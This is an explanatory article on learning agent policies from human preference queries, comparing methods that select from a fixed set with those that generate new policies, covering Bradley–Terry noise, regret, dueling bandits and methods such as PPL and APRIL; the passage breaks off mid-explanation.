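# Learning policies from human preference queries: selecting a policy versus generating one

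## Policies, preference queries and two ways to use the answers

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a person compares two behaviours of an artificial agent (a robot, a driving program, a chatbot) and says which is better. An algorithm uses many such answers to learn a *policy*, a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. More commonly in reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a formula that scores the agent's behaviour. Two groups of researchers independently introduced the preference-based approach in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later, and many researchers now also use it for other kinds of feedback, such as corrections and written comments.

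An algorithm can use the answers to select the best policy from an existing set or to generate new policies that fit the answers better. Selecting takes little computation, but the result can't be better than the best policy in the set. Generating new policies removes that limit, but it takes more computation, and the search relies on an estimate of what the person wants, which may be badly wrong after only a few answers.

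### A road with potholes

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), by Topin, Milani and colleagues, introduced a small driving task, PotholeWorld, that is useful for defining the basic terms. The agent travels 50 units along a three-lane road. At each step it observes its position (the *state*), chooses a lane (the *action*) and moves forward by a random distance between 0.5 and 1. It then receives a *reward*, a number equal to the distance it moved in lanes two and three, and 10 per cent less in lane one. Lanes two and three contain potholes, one every unit or two, and hitting one reduces the reward by 5.

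"Always take lane one" is a policy for this road, and so is a long list of positions at which to switch between lanes two and three. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Because the steps vary in length, the same policy produces a slightly different trajectory each time. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy that earns the most total reward on average. Staying in lane one earns about 45 out of a possible 50. Weaving between the potholes can earn more but requires a rule with many cases.

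Such a rule can be written as a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions ("is the position below 12.4?") that ends in an action. The tree's depth is the largest number of questions it can take to reach an action. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, one training method produced trees that earned 49.18 on average with an average depth of nearly 10, and another produced trees of depth about 1 that earned 45.39.

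Which tree is better depends on who has to use it. A fleet operator whose inspectors must read and approve the tree may well prefer the short one, but the reward as written has no term for depth. The designer could add one, but would then have to specify how many units of reward one level of depth is worth, which few people know. The same designer can probably choose the tree they prefer when shown both side by side.

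### Why comparing can be easier than scoring

Scoring is much harder in real driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) write that a proper score would have to cover progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, passengers' comfort, and effects on pedestrians and others outside the car. The designer has to measure each of these and combine them into one number. The right balance may also depend on the setting; *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions region, weather and whether the road is urban.

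Knox and colleagues also examined published reward functions for driving. For nine papers, they could calculate the total reward of two imaginary drives, one in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking spot. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total, although people can easily tell that crashing is worse. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably.

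The problem persists when language models write the reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a policy on it, and revises it based on the result. On two simulated humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of the resulting policies reached at least three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, but the two human raters judged all nine unnatural.

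People can often judge behaviour that they could neither perform nor specify. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the person to a sports coach, who usually cannot match the athlete but still gives useful feedback. However, people's judgements depend on what they can see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain, because contact force is hard to see on video. The raters gave scores instead of comparing pairs, but comparisons of the same footage could miss the force just as easily.

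### What a query can compare

A *preference query* is a question to a person about which of two options they prefer. The options can be short trajectory segments, whole trajectories, or whole policies, and the type of option limits what can be learned from the answer.

A segment might be the five steps around a single pothole. A person can judge it in seconds, and it shows local behavior, such as whether the car swerved in time. It doesn't show how the drive ended, which accounts for much of a drive's value.

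A whole trajectory includes the ending, so it can reveal that a person would rather arrive late than arrive with a damaged axle. But it cannot show a rate, such as how often a policy crashes, because a rate is an average over everything the policy might do. A policy that crashes once in a thousand drives will almost certainly look flawless in any one of them. The value of a policy is also an average. If $G(\tau)$ is the value of trajectory $\tau$, then the value of policy $\pi$ is $J(\pi) = E[G(\tau)]$, the expected value over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces. For each of the nine driving rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated how far a policy must travel per collision before driving scores better than staying parked. In all nine, this distance was shorter than their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17.

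Given enough trajectories, a viewer could still work out the crash rate, but no amount of footage reveals the depth of the tree. Adding a question whose "yes" and "no" branches lead to the same action makes a shallow tree deeper without changing how the car drives. A preference for shallow trees therefore concerns the whole policy and can't be seen in any single step. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a cap on the number of nodes in a tree, which can't be split into equivalent caps on its parts, and about fairness, which people generally measure across all the paths a policy can take. If the person cares about such things, the query has to show the policy, or at least a description of it, which takes more effort to judge than a short clip.

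### The Bradley–Terry model

People are not consistent. Asked the same question twice, they may answer differently, especially when the options are close. The usual way to handle this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a *utility* $u$, a number for how much the person values it, which the learner cannot observe, and sets the chance of preferring A to B at

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(u_A-u_B))}.$$

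The parameter $\beta$ controls the noise. At $\beta = 0$ every answer is a coin toss, and as $\beta$ grows the person picks the better option almost every time. (A large $\beta$ means *little* noise, which is easy to get backwards.)

The probability that the person picks A depends on the scaled difference $\beta(u_A-u_B)$. If it is 0.4, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or about 0.60. If it is 2.2, the probability is about 0.90. If the person is asked three times and the answers are independent, the majority favours the better option about 97 per cent of the time in the 2.2 case, but only about 65 per cent in the 0.4 case. However, when two options are close in utility, choosing the wrong one loses little utility.

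The formula uses only differences in utility, so the answers cannot fix the zero point. They cannot fix the scale either, because doubling all the utilities while halving $\beta$ leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Neither ambiguity affects the ranking of the options, which is enough for a recommendation. The model also predicts choices between pairs that nobody has asked about. If A's scaled utility is 0.4 above B's, and B's is 0.4 above C's, then A's is 0.8 above C's, and A should be chosen over C about 69 per cent of the time. Real preferences can break this rule because they depend on context. A person may reliably prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a model with one fixed number per option cannot represent such a cycle.

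### Policies as lists of features

Learning a separate utility for every policy is hopeless when there are thousands of possible trees, most of which will never appear in a query. Milani and colleagues therefore describe each policy by a short list of numbers, its feature vector $f$, and take the utility to be a weighted sum:

$$u(\pi) = \theta \cdot f = \theta_1 f_1 + \theta_2 f_2 + \dots$$

The learner tries to estimate the person's weights $\theta$. For PotholeWorld, the features are the average reward, the tree's depth, its number of leaves (end points), and whether it uses a particular action.

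Suppose utility depends on two of these features, with each unit of reward adding 1 and each level of depth subtracting 0.5. "Always take lane one" is a tree with a single leaf and no questions, so it has reward 45, depth 0 and utility 45. A ten-level tree that earns 49 has utility 49 − 5 = 44. With $\beta$ at 0.4, the scaled difference is 0.4, and the person picks the short tree 60 per cent of the time. For someone whose utility drops by 0.95 per level, the long tree's utility is 39.5, the scaled difference is 2.2, and they pick the short tree 90 per cent of the time.

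The long tree offers four more units of reward for ten more levels, so the break-even penalty is 0.4 per level. Each answer in favour of the short tree is evidence that the person's penalty is higher than 0.4. That evidence applies to every tree, including trees that nobody has built yet, so a learned $\theta$ is useful for judging policies outside the queries.

Milani and colleagues make the strong assumption that the features are known in advance and cover everything the person cares about. If the person dislikes frequent lane changes and no feature counts them, further answers will not help, and the learner may well attribute the dislike to depth or leaves. The linear form is less restrictive than it seems, because a feature can be any computation on the policy, including whether its depth is over five.

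### Selecting and generating

Let $\Pi_0$ be the set of policies available before the first query, $T$ the number of queries the method may make, and $\hat\pi_T$ the policy it recommends at the end.

A method **selects** if $\hat\pi_T$ belongs to $\Pi_0$ whatever the answers are. A method **generates** if it produces policies outside $\Pi_0$ and the answers influence which ones it produces.

The condition about influence excludes a case that could otherwise confuse matters. Imagine a program that adds a hundred random trees halfway through, without regard to anything the person has said. It could just as well have added them at the start, so it is selecting from a larger set, part of which turned up late. (Best-of-n sampling, in which a language model drafts n replies and a scorer keeps one, is a close relative.)

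Programs that generate policies often learn a utility model, but a program can also learn one and only select, or generate without one. Milani and colleagues tested a cut-down version of PASTEL, their method for breeding decision trees, that fits $\theta$ to the answers and then recommends the highest-scoring tree from the initial set. It selects, even though it has a complete model of the person's utility. Now take a program that starts with twenty trees, shows them to the person in pairs and keeps the winners. It swaps branches between the winners, alters some nodes, and shows the offspring in the next round. This program never estimates a utility, yet it generates, because the person's answers determine the parents and the final tree may be one that did not exist at the start. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, allow for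 such programs by distinguishing algorithms that learn a policy directly from the preferences from those that first fit a utility function or a model of the preference relation; both kinds produce a new policy.

Neither definition covers which pairs the person sees, and either kind of method can choose them well or badly. Suppose one tree earns more reward than another and is also shallower, with fewer leaves. Nearly everybody who likes reward and dislikes complexity will choose it, so the answer carries almost no information about how the person trades reward against depth. Either kind of method wastes queries by asking about such pairs. When one system beats another in an experiment, part of the gap may therefore come from better queries rather than from generating new policies.

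### The query budget and two kinds of regret

$T$ is the *query budget*. It stands for a person's time and patience, and it can be small. In their experiments, Milani and colleagues allow at most 20 queries on one task and 40 on PotholeWorld.

*Simple regret* is the shortfall of the final recommendation, the utility of the best policy minus the utility of $\hat\pi_T$. When "best" means the best achievable policy $\pi^*$, and $\Pi$ is the candidate set at the moment of recommending, the shortfall splits in two:

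$$u(\pi^*) - u(\hat\pi_T) = \Big[u(\pi^*) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi} u(\pi)\Big] + \Big[\max_{\pi \in \Pi} u(\pi) - u(\hat\pi_T)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the *coverage gap*, the utility lost because the candidate set lacks a better policy. The second is the *identification error*, the utility lost by recommending the wrong member of the set. If the best achievable tree has four levels and earns 48, its utility is 46 for the person in the earlier example, who subtracts 0.5 per level. If the initial set holds only the short tree (45) and the long one (44), a selecting method that learns the person's preferences perfectly still has a regret of 1, all from the coverage gap. If it recommends the long tree by mistake, the regret is 2. Further queries can correct this mistake, but they cannot add the missing tree to the set. Many papers on selecting measure simple regret against the best policy *in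 the set*, which excludes the coverage gap, so their figures may not be comparable with those of a generating method.

*Cumulative regret* adds up how far the policies shown in each query fell below the best one. Suppose one method shows policies 1 unit short of the best in each of ten queries, then recommends one of them. Its cumulative regret is 10 and its simple regret is 1. Another method shows policies 3 units short on average, because they make for informative comparisons, then recommends the best policy. Its cumulative regret is 30 and its simple regret is 0. Cumulative regret is the right measure when the person has to live with each option while the system learns, as with a news feed. Simple regret is the right measure for a car that drives only in simulation until the questions are over, because a bad candidate takes up only a minute of somebody's attention. Milani and colleagues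 score only the final recommendation, which in effect measures simple regret, though they rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, with higher values better.

### Why most experiments use simulated users

Computing either kind of regret requires knowing the person's true utilities, which are hidden. Most experiments therefore use a *simulated user*, a program that answers queries from a known $\theta$ or reward function, often with Bradley–Terry noise. The researcher can then compare the recommendation with the truth. Simulated users also make it easy to repeat runs. Milani and colleagues ran each method on 35 weight vectors with three random seeds each, which at 40 queries a run comes to 4,200 answers per method per task. They also give an ethical reason for simulating users, since user studies can burden people without a clear benefit to the research.

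The weakness of simulated users is that they usually answer according to the assumptions built into the learner. If the program's preferences are linear in four features and never change, the task is easy for a learner that assumes the same. Milani and colleagues acknowledge the assumption of static, linear preferences and the use of synthetic data as limitations. Real people also tire, misread the question and change their minds. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how far a reward function agrees with a person's stated preferences, but warns that the measure can mislead when those preferences do not reflect what the person believes. People also disagree with each other. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 on whether the agent had done its task, but at only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally.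 A result from simulated users is good evidence about how an algorithm behaves when its model of the person is correct, but much weaker evidence about how many questions a real person would have to answer.

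## Selecting the best policy from a fixed set

The simplest way to select a policy from preference queries is to keep a running champion. A program draws the first champion at random from the set. It then draws a challenger at random, shows the pair to the person, keeps whichever one the person prefers as champion, and repeats until the query budget runs out. Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, compare procedures of this type to the World Chess Championship, where a challenger takes the title by beating the champion.

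### The champion rule with noiseless answers

If the person always picks the policy they value more, the champion after $T$ queries is the best of the $T+1$ policies drawn so far. Suppose the draws are independent and the set is large. The best of $n$ draws then sits, on average, at quantile $n/(n+1)$ of the set, because $n$ random points on a line from 0 to 1 cut it into $n+1$ pieces of equal average length. The champion's expected quantile is therefore

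$$\frac{T+1}{T+2}.$$

This is 50 per cent before any query, 67 per cent after one, 86 per cent after five, 95 per cent after 20 and 98 per cent after 40. The first 20 queries add about 45 percentage points and the next 20 add about two.

A policy at a high quantile doesn't always have high utility, though. If utilities follow a bell curve, the champion is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean after 20 queries and 2.2 after 40, which would satisfy most people. But if one policy in a thousand is far better than all the others, a policy at the 98th percentile falls far short of it, and 41 draws have only a 4 per cent chance of including it.

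### Why the rule stalls when answers are noisy

Under the Bradley–Terry model, challenger $j$ replaces champion $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta u_j}}{e^{\beta u_i}+e^{\beta u_j}}.$$

The next champion depends only on the current one and on chance, so the sequence of champions is a Markov chain. Statisticians call this replacement probability Barker's acceptance rule, which Barker proposed in 1965 for a calculation about plasmas, according to *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021). They use such rules to make a random walk visit each state in proportion to a chosen weight. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) describes a version from psychology in which a participant's choices replace the formula. The participant repeatedly chooses between a current item and a proposed one, for instance by judging which is a cat, and the items that the chain visits most often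 show what the participant thinks a cat looks like. Psychologists want the chain to keep moving between items, whereas someone selecting a policy wants it to stop at the best one.

The same mathematics gives the long-run behaviour of the champion rule. (The derivation for policies and the figures below are original, not results from the literature.) Let $p_i$ be the long-run chance that policy $i$ is champion, and try $p_i = e^{\beta u_i}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the chances add up to 1. With $N$ policies in the set, each of the other $N-1$ is equally likely to be the next challenger. The chance that $i$ is champion and $j$ replaces it is then

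$$p_i \cdot \frac{1}{N-1}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta u_j}}{e^{\beta u_i}+e^{\beta u_j}} = \frac{e^{\beta u_i}\,e^{\beta u_j}}{Z\,(N-1)\,(e^{\beta u_i}+e^{\beta u_j})}.$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the title passes from $i$ to $j$ as often as from $j$ to $i$. This property, *detailed balance*, means the chances $p_i$ stay the same from one query to the next. Any policy can take the title from any other, and the champion sometimes keeps it, so the chain converges to these chances whichever policy starts as champion.

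In a set with one policy of scaled utility 3 and 99 policies of scaled utility 0, the person prefers the good policy to any other 95 per cent of the time. But its chance of being champion rises only from 1 per cent at the start to 12 per cent after 20 queries and 15 per cent after 40, and approaches a limit of $e^3/(e^3+99)$, or 17 per cent. The good policy loses the title after 21 duels on average, and then takes about 104 duels to regain it, because the program rarely draws it as challenger. If the answers were noiseless, its chance of being champion would approach 100 per cent.

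Adding mediocre policies makes things worse. With 999 of them instead of 99, the long-run chance falls to 2 per cent.

The example is harsh because it has one good policy and many equally poor ones. If the policies are instead spread evenly along the utility scale, the champion ends up close to the best policy, about $1/\beta$ below it on average. The person still picks the better of two policies 73 per cent of the time when their utilities differ by that much. The rule therefore finds a decent policy quickly and then fails to improve on it, even though the answers contain enough information to do so.

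### Counting the answers

The champion rule keeps no record of past answers, so a policy that has won 20 duels can lose its place through one careless reply. The obvious remedy is to repeat each duel and count. Hoeffding's inequality, which Bengs and colleagues describe as the common tool for this, limits how far the observed share of wins $\hat p$ can stray from the true win rate $p$ after $n$ independent answers:

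$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge c) \le 2e^{-2nc^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95 per cent confidence, gives a margin of error of $c=\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$. Identifying the better policy requires a margin no wider than the distance between $p$ and one half, which takes about $1.84/(p-\tfrac12)^2$ answers.

| True win rate of the better policy | Difference in scaled utility | Answers needed for one pair |
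|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.2 | about 738 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | about 184 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | about 46 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | about 12 |

Halving the distance between the win rate and one half quadruples the number of answers needed. These figures are conservative. At a win rate of 0.9, as in the earlier example, a majority of three answers is nearly always right, and at 0.6 a majority of about 65 is right 95 per cent of the time. But stopping after three answers requires knowing beforehand that the win rate is 0.9, and it usually isn't known.

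Bengs and colleagues describe an algorithm, Seq-Eliminate, that adds such repeats to the champion rule. It keeps asking about the same champion and challenger until the counts favour one of them with enough confidence, then discards the loser for good. It needs the preferences to be orderly: if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as it beats B and as often as B beats C. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy this. To find a policy that the best one would beat at most $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ of the time, with a chance of failure no greater than $\delta$, the basic version needs a number of queries on the order of

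$$\frac{K}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{K}{\delta}$$

for $K$ policies. The $K$ inside the logarithm is there because many duels give many chances for a mistake, so each one needs higher confidence than a single duel would. (A variant that first finds a strong champion in a small random subset can avoid this factor.)

For a hundred policies and overall confidence of 95 per cent, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 26 answers per duel at a win rate of 0.9, or about 2,600 for all 99 duels. At a win rate of 0.6, the total is about 41,000. Milani and colleagues allowed at most 40 queries on PotholeWorld.

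Another algorithm in the survey, Beat the Winner, makes the duels longer as it goes. It keeps the policies in a queue, and in round $l$ the two at the front compete until one has won $l$ times. The winner stays at the front and the loser goes to the back. In the example with one good policy, that policy loses a first-round duel 5 per cent of the time but a third-round duel only 0.1 per cent of the time, so once it reaches the front in a later round it will almost certainly stay there. However, giving all 100 policies a turn takes 99 rounds and at least 4,950 queries. Beat the Winner is proven to keep the total loss from queries in which neither policy is the best, a form of cumulative regret, below a fixed limit however many queries are made. This guarantee is of little use for judging a recommendation made after 40 queries.

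All of these counts assume that repeated answers are independent. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that this assumption suits a group of people who each cast a vote better than it suits one person, who may give the same wrong answer every time. In that case, repeating the question doesn't help. They instead check whether A is better than B by finding options that probably lie between the two and asking the person to compare each with both A and B. An option C counts as a vote for A if the person prefers A to C and C to B. This works when there are enough options between A and B, which is not the case for close pairs.

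### What "best" means when preferences run in a circle

Computer scientists study this kind of selection as the *dueling bandits* problem. In the older multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines, or arms, and tries to find the one that pays best. In the dueling version, the gambler learns only which of two arms won, not what either paid. Each arm has a fixed but unknown win rate against each other arm, and it beats that arm if the rate is above one half.

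The natural choice for the best arm is a *Condorcet winner*, an arm that beats every other arm, but there may not be one. Suppose a person prefers tree A to tree B 60 per cent of the time, B to C 60 per cent of the time, and C to A 60 per cent of the time. Every tree loses to another. An elimination method will still produce a winner, but which tree wins depends on the order of the comparisons. C wins if A and B are compared first, while A wins if B and C are compared first. Asking each question thousands of times would measure the preferences more accurately but would not remove the cycle.

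Several other definitions still apply when preferences form a cycle. A *Copeland winner* beats the largest number of other policies, so all three trees in the cycle are Copeland winners. The *Smith set* is the smallest group whose members all beat every policy outside it. If a fourth tree loses to A, B and C, the Smith set is A, B and C, and the person can at least discard the fourth tree. A *von Neumann winner* is a lottery over policies that wins at least half the time, on average, against any single policy. In the cycle, this means picking one of the three trees at random.

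The *Borda winner* is the policy with the highest average win rate, and it can differ from the Condorcet winner even when one exists. In an example from Bengs and colleagues, A beats both B and C 55 per cent of the time, and B beats C every time. A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner, with an average win rate of 72.5 per cent to A's 55. B's average is higher because it always beats C, a weak opponent, which seems a poor reason to recommend B to somebody who prefers A when shown the two together. Under the Bradley–Terry model with no ties, the same policy wins by all of these definitions, so the choice between them matters only when that model is wrong.

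### Cycles from a perfectly consistent person

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) show in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that comparing single trajectories can produce a preference cycle among policies, even if the person scores each trajectory consistently and never makes a mistake.

Comparing trajectories can favour the policy with the lower average reward, because even a noiseless answer shows only which trajectory was better, not by how much. For example, one policy might earn a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but its trajectories win only 10 per cent of the comparisons.

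With three policies the same effect can close a circle, as an old puzzle about dice illustrates. Suppose each policy produces three kinds of drive, all equally likely, with these values:

- Policy A: 2, 4 or 9
- Policy B: 1, 6 or 8
- Policy C: 3, 5 or 7

A drive from A beats a drive from B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. All three policies have an average value of 5. If A's best drive were worth 12 instead of 9, A's average would rise to 6, making it the best policy by expected value. But every comparison would come out the same, so no number of them could reveal the improvement.

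Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that when one policy has a higher expected value than another, its win rate exceeds one half by at least a fixed multiple of the difference in value. The policy with the highest expected value is then a Condorcet winner. The assumption holds, for example, when a person's chance of picking the better trajectory rises linearly with the difference in reward. If that chance is one half plus half the difference, the policy that occasionally earns 1 beats the steady one 54.5 per cent of the time, so counting wins over enough comparisons would identify the better policy.

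The right kind of noise helps, because how often the person's answers vary reflects how much the options differ in reward. Because the Bradley–Terry curve isn't a straight line, the wrong policy can win most of the time when the queries show single trajectories and $\beta$ is large enough to make the answers nearly noiseless. Queries that show whole policies, for instance by giving their average reward or showing many drives side by side, avoid this problem.

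Xu and colleagues define the best policy by a hidden reward. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) drops that requirement and proves that optimal policies can exist even when no reward function expresses the preferences.

### Learning a few weights instead of many utilities

An optometrist can find a good lens prescription among millions by asking a handful of "better or worse?" questions. Jamieson and Nowak use this example to show what a selection method gains from knowing how the options are related. An answer about one pair of lenses is informative about all similar lenses, so the optometrist doesn't have to treat each prescription as a separate option.

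Feature vectors play the same role for policies as in the previous section, so the program has to learn only the weights $\theta$, however many policies the set contains. Suppose the set contains a thousand decision trees, and a person cares about reward and depth, with an unknown penalty per level between 0 and 2. If the person would be indifferent between two trees at a penalty of 1, asking them to compare those trees halves the range. Choosing the shallower tree means the penalty is above 1, and choosing the deeper one means it is below 1. If each later question also halves the remaining range, ten noiseless answers determine the penalty to within 0.002, which is enough to rank nearly all the trees. Without features, a noiseless tournament needs 999 duels just to find the best tree.

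Features also change how a program deals with noise. It can fit $\theta$ by logistic regression, using the difference between the two feature vectors in each query to predict the answer. Answers about different pairs then all help estimate the same few weights, so the program can ask about many different pairs once each instead of asking about one pair 184 times. This also partly avoids the problem of a person repeating the same mistake.

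Jamieson and Nowak worked out how many queries such structure can save. They place $n$ objects at known positions in a $d$-dimensional space. The person has an ideal point in that space, unknown to the program, and prefers whichever object is closer to it. (A weighted sum of features is a special case in which the ideal point is very far away in the direction of $\theta$.) For any two objects, the points equally distant from both form a flat boundary, and the person's answer shows which side of that boundary the ideal point is on. The boundaries cut the space into cells, one for each possible ranking. The number of possible rankings grows only like $n^{2d}$, compared with $n!$ when there is no structure.

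Their algorithm adds the objects one at a time in random order and asks a question only if earlier answers don't already settle it. Once it has ranked $k$ objects, the next object has $k$ possible comparisons, each still unsettled with probability at most a constant times $d/k^2$. The new object therefore needs about $d/k$ questions on average, and the total over all $n$ objects grows like $d\log n$.

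This result depends on strong assumptions. The positions must be known and capture everything that affects the preferences, and the person must always answer consistently. The figure is also an average that treats every possible ranking as equally likely, and in two or more dimensions some arrangements need at least $n-1$ questions. Finally, the program must choose its questions based on earlier answers. If it chose pairs at random, it would have to ask about almost all of them to recover the full ranking.

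In simulations with 100 objects and noiseless answers, Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions. That minimum is about 12 for objects on a line, whereas sorting 100 unrelated objects takes at least 525 questions.

The results with human judgements were less clean. Jamieson and Nowak took people's ratings of how similar 100 audio signals were and converted them into answers about which of two signals was closer to a third. With the signals placed in two dimensions, the error-tolerant version of the algorithm used 14.5 per cent of the possible comparisons, or roughly 700 for each ranking. The rankings disagreed with 31 per cent of the answers. Most of this error came from the two-dimensional positions rather than from asking too few questions, since the positions, which Jamieson and Nowak had fitted to the full set of similarity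 ratings, already disagreed with 23 per cent of the answers. In three dimensions the two figures were 29 and 21 per cent.

### Choosing a walking gait for an exoskeleton

*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) also used this kind of search, with people wearing a lower-body exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs. Engineers can measure how much energy a gait uses, but comfort is harder to put into a formula. Users therefore walked in the device and said which of two trials they preferred. An algorithm called CoSpar used their answers to adjust the parameters that define the gait. If the available settings are fixed beforehand, this is selecting from a fixed set in which each combination of settings is one policy.

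CoSpar also let users suggest improvements. A suggestion can point to settings that neither trial included, so it may be more informative than a choice between two gaits. In the experiments, CoSpar consistently found parameters that the users preferred, which is evidence that people can answer such queries about their own bodies well enough for an algorithm to use. However, the regret of the chosen gaits is unknown, as it always is with real users.

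Searching many parameters at once is much harder. Six parameters with ten settings each give a million gaits, and computing an estimate for all of them after every answer is slow. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) presents LineCoSpar, a method that searches along one line through the space of settings at a time. Simulations and human trials supported it as an efficient way to search many parameters. The trials also showed that users' preferences followed measurable properties of how dynamic a gait was, but that the underlying utilities differed from person to person. One user's favourite setting is therefore a reasonable first guess for the next user, whose own preferences must still be queried.

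### The limit that no number of queries removes

Counting, elimination and shared features all reduce the identification error. With enough suitable queries and a correct model of the person, this error goes to zero, and the total shortfall then equals the coverage gap.

A larger set can shrink the gap but may also raise the identification error. Under the champion rule, increasing the number of mediocre rivals from 99 to 999 cut the good policy's long-run chance from 17 to 2 per cent, and the work Seq-Eliminate requires grows at least in proportion to the number of policies. Shared features reduce this conflict because the number of weights stays the same however large the set is. The work then shifts from the person to the computer, which has to build every policy and run it to measure features such as average reward.

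Even if the person had unlimited patience, adding random policies to the set would be a slow way to find unusual ones. A tree for PotholeWorld might need ten thresholds, each within a narrow stretch of road. If a random threshold has a one in ten chance of being right, and the rest of the tree is already correct, only one random tree in ten billion will have all ten right. A program that has learned the person's weights can calculate that such a tree would be worth more than anything in the set, but it cannot recommend the tree if it only selects from the set.

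## Generating new policies from the answers

A program can recommend a tree that nobody has built only if it builds the tree itself. Most programs that generate policies from preferences repeat the same steps:

1. Run one or more policies and record their behaviour.
2. Show a person two of the recordings and store the answer.
3. Refit the preference model to all the answers so far.
4. Search for a policy that the preference model rates higher than the current one.
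5. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

Only step 2 takes up the person's time. In step 4, the preference model rates policies in place of the person, so the program can try thousands of them without asking a question. Repeating the loop lets the person correct the model when it gives a bad policy a high rating, because the policies that the search finds appear in later queries. Alternating between asking and generating is called *interleaving*. A program could instead ask all its questions first and search once at the end. This would still count as generating, but the person would never judge what the search found.

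### Learning from a ranking of robot behaviour

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, one of the two groups that introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, wanted to train swarms of small robots. An engineer can recognise a swarm that explores a building well, but can hardly write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), the robot therefore showed one policy at a time, and an expert ranked it against all the policies shown before it.

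Each policy in the PPL method is a neural network with 121 adjustable numbers that turns readings from eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors. These numbers make poor features for a preference model because a tiny change to one of them can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, which changes everything it does afterwards. PPL instead builds features automatically from what happens when the policy runs. It records the sensor and motor values at every time step, groups similar values into "sensorimotor states", and uses the share of time spent in each state as the feature vector $f$.

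Utility is again a weighted sum, $w \cdot f$. To find the weights, PPL solves

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum \xi_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot(f_i-f_j)\ \ge\ 1-\xi_{ij},\quad \xi_{ij}\ge 0$$

for every pair in which the expert ranks policy $i$ above policy $j$. The constraint requires the better policy to score at least 1 higher. The slack $\xi_{ij}$ measures how far a pair falls short of that, and $C$ sets the price of falling short. Small weights are preferred because they keep the model from fitting a few rankings with extreme values.

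To find the next policy, the program makes seven random variations of the best network, runs them, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats. In one experiment it did this ten times between calls to the expert, so it tried 70 policies for each one that the expert saw. The score includes a bonus for behaving differently from earlier policies. Without the bonus, exploring new states would not raise the score, because the model gives zero weight to states that no ranked policy has visited.

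Akrour and colleagues tested PPL in simulation, with a program acting as the expert. In a maze, PPL reached the goal after showing the expert 39 policies on average. Without a preference model to filter out poor candidates, the expert had to judge 140. On a task in which two robots had to explore together, PPL needed to show the expert about a tenth as many policies. But when the preference model used the 121 network values as features instead of the sensorimotor states, PPL lost its advantage in the maze.

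The saving is in the number of policies shown. The number of questions answered is larger, because placing a policy in a ranking takes several comparisons. Building a ranking of 39 policies one at a time can take up to 171 comparisons, even with an efficient sorting method.

### Choosing a policy that might beat the best so far

In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) reduced each call to a single preference query about whether the new policy's trajectory is better than the best one so far. They also replaced the novelty bonus with a calculation of how useful it would be to show each candidate.

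Many different weight vectors may fit the answers so far. For each of them, the person ends up with whichever is better, the new trajectory or the old favourite. APRIL looks for the policy that maximises the average of this,

$$E_w\big[\max(w\cdot f_{\text{new}},\ w\cdot f_{\text{best}})\big].$$

Suppose the current favourite is worth 45. Candidate A is worth 45.5 under every plausible set of weights, while candidate B is worth 49 under half of them and 41 under the other half. B's average value is 45, but the person can keep the favourite if B turns out to be worse. The expected result is therefore (49 + 45)/2 = 47 from showing B and 45.5 from showing A, so the program shows B. Averaging over all plausible weights is too slow in practice, so APRIL approximates the average by fitting the model twice for each candidate, once as if the person had preferred the new trajectory and once as if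 they had not.

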